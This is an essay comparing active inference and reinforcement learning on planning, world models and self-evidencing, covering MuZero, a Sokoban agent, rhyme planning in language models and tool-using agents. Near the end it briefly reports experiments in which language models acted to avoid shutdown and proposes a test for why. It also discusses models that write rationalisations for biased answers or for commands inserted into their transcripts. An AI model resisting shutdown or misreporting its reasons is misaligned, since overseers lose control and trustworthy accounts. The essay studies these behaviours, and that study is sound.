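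The remaining difference is how the agent gets its goal. In reinforcement learning the goal comes from a reward, while Friston and colleagues' intentional agent has a state it intends to reach. They say this agent learns to play Pong without optimising any reward or cost, but their penalty for actions that lead away from the goal is itself a cost. They also chose the intended states, which are those in which the paddle hits the ball. Another designer could have rewarded the agent for reaching the same states.

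A reward can even reproduce the intentional agent's backward calculation. If every move in the Tower of Hanoi gives a reward of −1 until the balls match the target, the target arrangement has a value of 0, arrangements one move away have a value of −1, those two moves away −2, and so on. An agent five moves from the target can choose a move that leads to a value of −4 and continue in the same way along a shortest route. With a correct model of the possible moves, it would solve every problem that the intentional agent solved. Friston and colleagues took the idea of working backwards from dynamic programming, which is also the standard way to calculate these values.

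Not all active inference agents plan, either. The non-planning agent that Paul and colleagues tested on the pole and the maze also minimises variational free energy. It keeps a running "risk" score, strengthening the links between recent states and the actions it took in them when the score is below 0.5 and weakening those links when it is higher. The sooner the environment provides a positive reward, the faster the risk falls, so the method works much like model-free reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell whether an agent plans from which of the two traditions it comes from.

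### MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero, a reinforcement-learning agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to play chess, Go and Atari games without being given their rules. It converts what it observes into a hidden state and learns to predict how each action would change that state and what reward would follow. Before every move, it plans by searching through many possible sequences of actions in this learned model and favouring those with the best predicted results.

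MuZero doesn't have a generative model in the sense that active inference requires, because its training only requires its hidden states to predict rewards, values and good moves, not future observations. Its hidden states could therefore leave out the colour of the sky in a game if the colour never affected the score.

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, is almost the reverse. It learns a model that can reconstruct its observations from hidden states, using a training objective closely related to variational free energy. It then improves its policy by practising on sequences of events that the model generates. When it acts, though, it applies that policy to its current hidden state without first searching through simulated futures.

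Later systems have kept these two designs. EfficientZero V2 (2024) still searches before it acts, as MuZero does. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded gameplay, by practising inside its model. It acts without a search.

Read strictly, the 2018 definition of adaptive active inference excludes both designs. MuZero compares futures without a generative model of its observations, and Dreamer has such a model but doesn't use it to compare futures when it acts. MuZero seems the better candidate, because comparing futures distinguishes a planner from a thermostat. MuZero's score for a sequence of actions has no term for information gain, but the planning heating controller had no such term either.

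### Planning inside a model-free agent

"Model-free" describes how a network is trained. Such training may still produce a network that computes predictions nobody built into it, just as natural selection, which doesn't plan, has produced animals that do.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

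The agent is a DRC, a type of neural network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three main layers and performs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves. Agents of this type already behaved as if they planned, since they solved more puzzles when they had extra time to compute and had outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. But good rules of thumb might have produced the same results.

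Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their investigation had three stages:

1. **Finding a plan.** They guessed that the network might record two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either entry could also be "never". They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to read these entries from the network's activity. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board.
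2. **Watching the plan form.** When they read out the whole board, the entries joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some puzzles the network began with a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before acting, its recorded plans became better predictions of what it later did.
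3. **Changing the plan.** They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent towards the long one.

In the third stage, they used 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and another 200 in which a box had two. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also altered the activity using probes with random settings.

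| What Bush and colleagues changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the recorded routes influence what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual examples in which the network dropped a bad route. A network could also record its own future moves without comparing them with anything, just as a person can know the way to work by habit. The replaced routes count against this explanation, as do cases where the agent planned in levels whose walls appeared or disappeared, which resemble the maze with the closed door. A version of the spoiled-juice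 test would help, but it would be hard to run on an agent that has only had one goal.

Despite this uncertainty, the Sokoban agent is a serious problem for the claim that reinforcement learning can't explain planning. It learned from rewards without an explicit model, yet it seems to work backwards from its targets, which Friston and colleagues treat as the mark of intentional behaviour. They also write that an "unexplainable neural network" could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. This network, however, was explainable enough that a probe with 160 parameters could decode its routes.

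Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its architecture or training. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another.

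Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the current state fully.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
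- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. δ is the maximum failure rate.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P that a particular action leads from one state to another. The error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot pushes a sticky door ten times, and each push has a probability of 0.3 of opening it. The robot's first action must declare which of two goals it will pursue: that the door opens at most *r* times, or that it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, "more" is the better bet, with a probability of 0.62. When *r* is 3, "at most" is better, with a probability of 0.65. A perfect robot therefore switches from "more" to "at most" when *r* reaches 3.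 Someone who had never seen the door could work out from the switch that it opens between about 26% and 36% of the time.

More pushes give a better estimate. With P at 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem limits the error to 0.097 for goals of depth 51 and to 0.0097 for goals of depth 5,001.

The result does not extend to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour for such immediate goals reveals nothing about the size of the probabilities. An agent could always pick the action most likely to work without knowing whether it works 30% or 90% of the time. The animal on the riverbank faces roughly this kind of choice, so the theorem doesn't support the argument that the animal needs a model to survive.

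Two later papers changed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. A separate proof shows that it is enough for an agent to be good at choosing between just two sequences of subgoals.

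Cifuentes finds the extension to limited observation somewhat counterintuitive, because it covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. It covers such an agent because the test goals have no time limit. The agent can make the right bet with its first action and then wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, so it needs to know the odds but not how to find the door. Cifuentes also points out that an agent whose goals concern its observations, rather than the underlying states, may not need to know the underlying world. This exception matters here because active inference usually defines preferences over observations.

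Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is about equally good at everything. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, a less than optimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will do worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small errors can add up, so that an agent that does 99% as well as the best possible agent at each of 100 independent stages does only 37% as well overall.

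Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the sticky door, with the same failure rate and a depth of 51, their method limits the error to 0.038 instead of 0.097. At a depth of 5,001 their limit is looser, 0.026 instead of 0.0097, because part of it doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. Their procedure also needs the true probability to issue a certificate, so it is better suited to checking an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

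The original theorem is less fragile than this objection suggests. Richens and colleagues state it for all goals up to a given depth, but their proof uses only a small set of them. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error as long as the agents did well on average.

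Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because its entries would switch at the right number of door openings. The table would contain a world model in this sense without comparing two futures. Researchers still need experiments like those on the Sokoban agent to find out whether an agent compares futures.

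Richens and colleagues think such experiments can be circular, because an agent that adapts sensibly when someone alters its representations must already have a causal model. This objection would be fair if researchers assumed that the agent would adapt, but Bush and colleagues measured whether it did. When they altered the agent's representation of the box's route in the first layer, it adapted only 56% of the time.

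Richens and colleagues present their theorem as support for active inference and other theories that assume agents have models. The theorem supports these theories for agents that can achieve many long-term goals. But the free energy principle treats everything that persists as a model of its surroundings, including things like pendulums that can't be given goals, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. Richens and colleagues reject an older result, the good regulator theorem, partly because it would count an agent that always took the same action as a model of its environment.

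### Rewards and preferred observations

An active inference agent has preferred observations where a reinforcement-learning agent has rewards. Making the preferred probability of each outcome proportional to exp(reward) converts rewards into preferences. An outcome's surprisal under these preferences is then a constant minus its reward, so an agent that collects more reward on average has less surprising outcomes on average.

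The two kinds of agent can still choose differently. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 2, while another gives 2 on 73% of pulls and 1 on the rest. An agent that maximises reward takes the first lever. Converting the rewards into preferences gives a probability of 0.73 for the larger reward and 0.27 for the smaller one. The second lever matches these probabilities exactly, so its risk is zero, compared with 0.31 nats for the first, and an active inference agent that can see the rewards clearly will favour it.

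Multiplying the rewards by ten before converting them raises the preferred probability of the larger payment to 0.99995. The first lever's risk is then almost zero and the second's is 2.11 nats, so both agents choose the first. In *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) analyse the limit in which preferences become infinitely sharp. In that limit, active inference maximises reward in fully observed environments, subject to the restriction on the standard method's planning depth described earlier.

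In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid and colleagues (2021) tested active inference against reinforcement learning in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake. They treat reward as an observation that an agent can prefer, like any other. Without any rewards, their active inference agents could explore and form preferences from what they observed. Learning preferences this way makes an agent less dependent on its designer, but an agent that learns to prefer whatever it often observes may come to prefer something bad for it.

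With this conversion, we can also say what a reward-seeking agent gathers evidence for. The Sokoban agent's preferred observations are boxes on targets, so when it solves a puzzle, it gathers evidence for a model of something that solves puzzles. As with the heating controller that regulates somebody else's room, this isn't evidence for the agent's own existence, because the program would still exist if it failed every puzzle.

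### Rewards that come from a body

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, ties reward to the agent's needs. They describe a body by several internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point. The body's distance from these set points is the "drive", and an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

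For example, suppose an animal's energy is 4 units below its set point, each meal adds 2 units, and the drive is the square of the distance from the set point.

| Meal | Energy relative to set point | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 → −2 | 16 → 4 | 12 |
| Second | −2 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 |
| Third | 0 → +2 | 0 → 4 | −4 |

The same food is very valuable to a starving animal but has negative value for a full one. A reward function that gave a fixed number of points per meal would not capture this difference.

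Here reward and evidence coincide. If the animal's preferred energy level is normally distributed around the set point, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the formula for the thermostat's surprisal also applies to the animal. The first meal lowers the surprisal by 6 nats, which is half the reward, and the ratio is the same for every meal. An animal that seeks this reward gathers evidence for a model of itself as a well-fed animal.

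Without discounting, the rewards over a day add up to the drive in the morning minus the drive at night, so an animal that starved until evening and then ate would earn the same total as one that had been comfortable all day. If later rewards count for less, maximising total reward becomes equivalent to keeping the deviations small throughout the day, with earlier deviations counting for more.

A homeostatic reward doesn't make an agent plan. A Q-learner with a table covering every combination of place and hunger could learn to eat before a shortage simply because doing so had worked in the past. It would act in advance, as in allostasis, but still be reactive in Friston and colleagues' sense. A system like MuZero, given the same reward, would compare futures by their effects on its own body.

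In most simulations, however, that body is a few numbers in a program. When the energy variable reaches zero, the program ends the episode and starts another with a full reserve. A robot's continued operation depends more directly on its actions if it has to find its own charger, although a flat battery only stops it until somebody plugs it in.

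## Language-model agents that use tools

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually train it further to hold conversations. Many now also run it in a loop in which it calls tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and receives the results. A model running in such a loop is a language-model agent.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that language models already fitted active inference in most respects, and mainly lacked a tight feedback loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. But a tight loop isn't enough for adaptive active inference. The thermostat with the metal coil has one, yet it never compares two outcomes. A language model could also react to the results of its actions without having predicted them.

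### A model that only predicts text

Kulveit and colleagues compare training to perception. The model receives text from the internet much as an animal receives sensations. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the surprisal of the actual next token by making it more probable. If a model gives "boil" a probability of 0.01 after "the kettle began to", the surprisal of "boil" is 4.61 nats. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the surprisal to 0.69 nats. The model can't lower surprisal by acting during training, because people have already written the text.

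To show how peculiar a language model's sensations are, Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine hearing only human conversations that jump every few minutes to a different year, context and set of speakers. Someone who overheard that a woman had drawn her sword against heretics would have to consider medieval history, a fantasy tale and a video game as possible settings. On this view, it isn't surprising that language models sometimes present invented facts as true, since nothing in their training ties them to one time and place.

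Once training is over, the prompt supplies the model's sensory states, and the tokens it writes are its active states. Before writing each token, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, which estimates how likely that token would be to come next in a text of this kind. The model can therefore assign a number to every possible action without considering what the action would lead to, as the lookup table in the maze did for every passage.

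A language model's output can still change the world when people publish it on web pages, carry out plans it contains, feed it to other software, or learn a new concept from it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that once such effects feed back into training, models will learn to change the world to match their own predictions.

Text could become more predictable as models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose people write "grey" 60% of the time and "gray" the rest, while a model always writes the more common spelling. If the model's pages make up a quarter of the text that trains its successor, the share of "grey" rises to 70%, and the average surprisal of the spelling falls from 0.67 to 0.61 nats. But the model did not choose "grey" to make text more predictable, because ordinary training fits the weights to existing text and does not reward a model for having written some of it.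 The loop lowers surprisal as a thermostat does, which is mere active inference. A drive to make the world predictable would probably need a training method that rewarded models for making it so.

### Planning the end of a line

A network trained only to predict tokens might still learn to plan, as the Sokoban agent seems to have done from rewards alone. Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for such planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model that improvises, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, from one that chooses the rhyme earlier and writes the line to lead up to it.

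In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, as it continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that next line, the researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for both "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. In another test on 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

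*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, and it must also cause the model to write a context that suits the word. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" in between even without that representation, so the second condition fails.

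They tested both conditions on Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter version wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest versions always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made it much more likely to write "an". Neither change had much effect on sentences that called for "a", the more common article and the one a model would write by default.

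This is planning over two words, and one could object that "an accountant" works like a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where a single unit is much less plausible. Their results were weaker on couplets, where the larger Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but did not write the rest of the line to suit it.

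In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of open models and distinguished the information a model contains from the information it uses. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from the model's activity. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the next line, although the rhyme was on average eight tokens away. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

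They then intervened by copying in the activity at the line break from a run in which the first line called for a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The confidence interval was wide, from 48% to 78%, because they had only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, the change had almost no effect. Those models apparently took the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever they needed it, even though a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

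Whether a language model plans when it writes verse varies between models, and decoding a future word from a network is poor evidence that the network plans. Even the positive results do not meet the 2018 definition. Claude had two candidate words active at the line break, which could mean it was comparing them, but both may have been active simply because they rhyme. A model can also end a line with "rabbit" just by writing the word, and nothing outside the model can interfere. None of these experiments required a model to anticipate how something else would respond, as an agent must when it runs a program or sends an email.

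### From predicting text to answering people

Developers make a chat model by training a text predictor on examples of instructions and good responses. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which people or another model rate its replies. The user's messages are the chat model's sensory states, and the tokens of its reply are its active states. Its next observation is the user's answer, so the loop between action and perception runs through a person.

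A rating usually applies to a whole reply, so training can favour an opening sentence whose benefit comes only at the end. The model doesn't have to compare possible replies as it writes, just as a Q-learner can eat before a shortage without planning to.

Many chat models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it possible to compare plans explicitly. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe methods that have a model write several plans, evaluate each one and continue with the best. If each plan is evaluated by what it would lead to, and the choice depends on that evaluation, the model and the program around it together meet the 2018 definition, with a horizon as long as the plans they produce.

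However, the comparison a model writes out may not be the one that determines its choice. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised it. The paper treats this as a sign of implicit planning, because the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the explanation. The result also means that a model can write a careful list of pros and cons after it has already decided. Experimenters could test for this by stopping a model halfway, swapping the outcomes it has predicted for two plans, and letting it continue. If the choice depends on the written predictions, it should change when they are swapped, just as the planner in the maze changed direction when an engineer swapped its entries.

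### How far the loop has closed

A language-model agent with tools can act on things other than a reader. Its tool calls and messages are active states, and its sensory states include web pages, files and error messages. For example, an agent that repairs software can edit a line of code, run the program and read any error a few seconds later.

Kulveit and colleagues had this fast loop in view in 2023, when chat models were beginning to search the web, but they called it a minimal version. They were more interested in a slower loop, in which what a model does after its release shapes later training. They foresaw three ways for it to close:

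1. **Outputs train a successor.** Model-written text enters the next training set, by accident or on purpose. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a large model generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning to train smaller ones.
2. **Conversations train later versions.** Developers collect users' exchanges with a model and use them for further training.
3. **Learning never stops.** The model's weights change continuously in response to what it does and what happens next.

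By late 2026, the fast loop is closed for any agent that reads its tools' results. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools, so the consequences of a model's own actions shape its weights before release. The first two of the slower routes are available, though they take months. Continuous learning is still unusual. An agent's weights normally don't change during a day's work, and what it learns remains only in its transcript or notes.

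In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues saw a more fundamental difference between language models and organisms than the missing loop. An organism's model has to "capture and control the sensory consequences of action" to keep its body alive, so the organism constantly tests its best guesses. They consider this essential for genuine understanding, and call the models that generative AI learns passive. Kulveit and colleagues, responding to an early version of the article, expected the difference to mostly disappear as the loop tightened.

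In a later commentary, *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) write that training is almost exclusively passive, and that current models can't choose what to attend to, read or ignore. This fairly describes learning from a fixed body of text, but it fits a tool-using agent much less well, because the agent decides which file to open and which page to skip. Pezzulo et al. accept that a system without a body could learn interactively, and give the example of a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. The part of their criticism about staying alive is harder to answer with tools, since an agent's weights and memory don't depend on what it reads.

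### Does the agent predict what its tools will return?

An agent might need to free disk space with a script that deletes old files. The script has a preview mode that lists the files without deleting them, and the agent runs the preview first. It may have predicted that the script could delete something important and that the preview would show whether it will. In that case, it acts like the gambler who pays to learn which arm is better. Or it may run the preview because programmers in its training data usually do.

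Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by telling the agent, in the script's documentation, that a fault makes the preview print the same list every time. An agent that chose the preview for its information should then look for another way to check the files, such as listing the folder itself, while one that follows a habit should run the preview anyway. This resembles the test with the spoiled juice, but it removes the value of information instead of the value of a drink. A single trial would prove little because an agent may have seen many warnings about faulty previews during training, so the experimenters would need to invent new faults and tools.

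An easier test would be to ask an agent to predict what the tool will return before each call, then score the prediction. A good score would show that the agent has a usable model of its tools, but not whether that model helped it choose the call. The agent could be ignoring its predictions, as the chess program did. The theorem that general agents contain world models likewise doesn't show whether agents use those models to choose actions.

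The length of the tasks that agents complete doesn't show how far ahead they plan, either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. But an agent could complete 16 hours of work by correcting 960 spelling mistakes, each of which would take a person a minute, without ever planning beyond the next sentence.

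Feedback alone can also let an agent complete longer tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that small errors add up when no person is there to catch them, so a recipe designed and carried out with 98% accuracy could still end with the cake in the fridge. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time completes them all only 36% of the time. If it reads the result of every step and repairs nine out of ten failures, its chance rises to 90%. The improvement comes from correcting mistakes after they happen, which is closer to homeostasis than to planning.

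| System | Sensory states | Active states | Actions it compares | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | The prompt | Next token | Possibly a few ways to end a line | A few words in the verse experiments |
| Chat model | The user's messages | Tokens of the reply | Plans, if it writes them out and they affect its choice | Usually one reply |
| Tool-using agent | Tool results, files, messages | Tool calls and messages | Calls or plans, if their predicted results affect its choice | From one call to a whole task |

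Whether the conditions in the fourth column hold depends on the agent. A program that requires a model to list several commands, predict the result of each and run the best one engages in adaptive active inference by the 2018 definition, regardless of what happens inside the network. If an agent only writes its next command, experiments like the one with the preview are needed to determine whether it also does so.

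### Whose existence the agent would be evidence for

Calling an agent self-evidencing requires specifying which system's existence is in question. Barandiaran and Almendros find this difficult even for a plain language model. The system could be the text that the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. An agent with tools adds another candidate, the scaffold, which is the program that runs the agent's loop, carries out its tool calls and stores its notes. For agents that work in groups, the system could also be the group.

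| Candidate | What ends it | What the agent's work usually does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Somebody deletes the last copy | Nothing |
| Running session | The task is finished, the budget runs out or somebody stops it | Success often ends it sooner |
| Scaffold | Its developers abandon it | Very little |
| Group of agents | No member is left to continue the work | Members may start or restart others |
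| Series of models | The developer stops training successors | A little, through its reputation and its text |

The weights are the most durable candidate for the self-evidencing system in a language-model agent, but the least suitable. They are a file that stays the same whether the agent repairs the software or ruins it, so they self-evidence only in the undemanding sense that a stone does.

A running session seems more promising, because it has a beginning, an end and a very clean boundary. Leaving aside any random choice of tokens, someone with the weights and the complete transcript could recompute all the network's internal activity. Measuring that activity would therefore tell them nothing more about the outside world, and the transcript screens off the inside far better than the beam separates the pendulum clocks. But a pocket calculator has an equally clean boundary between its keys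 and its display. A session's goals also tend to work against its survival, since an agent that repairs the software in ten minutes ends its session then, while one that keeps failing may run all night.

A group of agents resembles the loops of processes that sustain a cell more closely than a single agent does. Suppose one agent plans the work, another writes the code and a third checks it, and each restarts either of the others if it stops responding. The group can then outlast every session in it. If the agents also noticed when one of them was slowing down and acted before it stopped, they would be responding to a trend that threatens the group. But the group needs servers and somebody to pay for them, and it provides neither. The engineer who wrote the restart rule could also delete it without affecting the agents' ability to write code.

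The last row comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who say that the slower loop would close only if successive models were similar enough to identify with one another. The series of models would then be what acts and perceives, a little like a lineage of bacteria. Developers keep models that people find useful and retire others, so a model's behaviour affects whether it has successors. But this happens through selection, which doesn't require any model to anticipate it.

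Language models have acted to avoid being shut down in experiments, but this does not show that they act to preserve themselves. A model might resist shutdown to finish its task, to follow an ambiguous instruction or to imitate stories about AI, and switching off a session normally leaves the weights untouched. A more informative test would be to announce the shutdown before the task is finished in some trials and afterwards in others. An agent that resisted only before finishing would be protecting the task. If it resisted in both cases, there would have to be another explanation, which could still be imitation.

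Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". They say an agent must produce or sustain itself, have norms that arise from what it needs to continue, and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. In their view, ChatGPT fails the first two, and it partly fails the third because it does nothing until a prompt arrives.

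They are right about self-production, and giving a model a list of tools doesn't change that. Their argument about the source of interaction is weaker for agents. They say that a language model is reactive because it has no internal state, yet in Gemma-3-27B the activity at a line break controls the rhyme several words later. That activity follows entirely from the text so far, but a planner's next move likewise follows from its stored map and preferences. They also observe that a model never identifies its own mistake unless someone prompts it. For an agent with tools, an error message can serve as the prompt, and they accept that additions such as tools bring the model closer to their third condition.

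Like the heating controller that plans, some language-model agents compare predicted outcomes, but their own persistence rarely depends on the results. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that minimising expected free energy could be an artificial agent's own norm, although they acknowledge the objection that a model of an autonomous system need not itself be autonomous.

### An agent that reads a record of its own actions

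After a language-model agent calls a tool, the call stays in the transcript, which the model rereads before it writes anything else. This makes it unclear whether the agent is a strange particle, whose active states have no direct influence on its internal states. The same software can be described in two ways. If the tool call itself is the active state and the network reads it, then an active state directly influences internal states and the agent is an ordinary particle. If the call is an active state only when it is sent, and the copy in the transcript is a sensory state, then the call influences internal states only through sensory states, as a strange particle requires.

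A strange particle must also have no noticeable random fluctuations. Language models commonly choose each token partly at random, so the agent would qualify only with this randomness turned off. It would then have no uncertainty about its past actions, since a complete transcript would list them.

An agent has more to infer when its record is incomplete. A long task can outgrow the text a model can read at once, and the scaffold may then replace the early part of the transcript with a summary. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the protagonist of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Suppose such an agent finds that a file is missing, and its summary doesn't mention the file. If the chance that it deleted the file earlier was 0.3, and the independent chance that a colleague did was 0.1, it should be 81% confident that it deleted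 the file itself. The agent has to infer its own action here, as the fish has to infer whether it is swimming. But an engineer can remove the need for this inference by adding one line to the summary, without making the agent any better or worse at planning.

Kulveit and colleagues noticed a related oddity in plain text predictors, whose output becomes part of their input without being marked as their own. They liken this to delusions of control, in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences, and suggest separating a model's text from the user's. Chat models and agents now generally receive text labelled with its source. In their 2025 commentary, Pezzulo and colleagues point out that even primitive organisms can tell effects they have produced from other events, using corollary discharge, an internal copy of the command sent to the muscles.

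A label in a transcript serves a similar purpose less securely, because it is just more text and whoever controls the scaffold can write it. Someone could insert a command that the agent never issued and label it as the agent's own, and the agent would probably explain why it had run the command. Comparing the agent's explanations of inserted and genuine commands would show whether it has any access to its past actions beyond the transcript.
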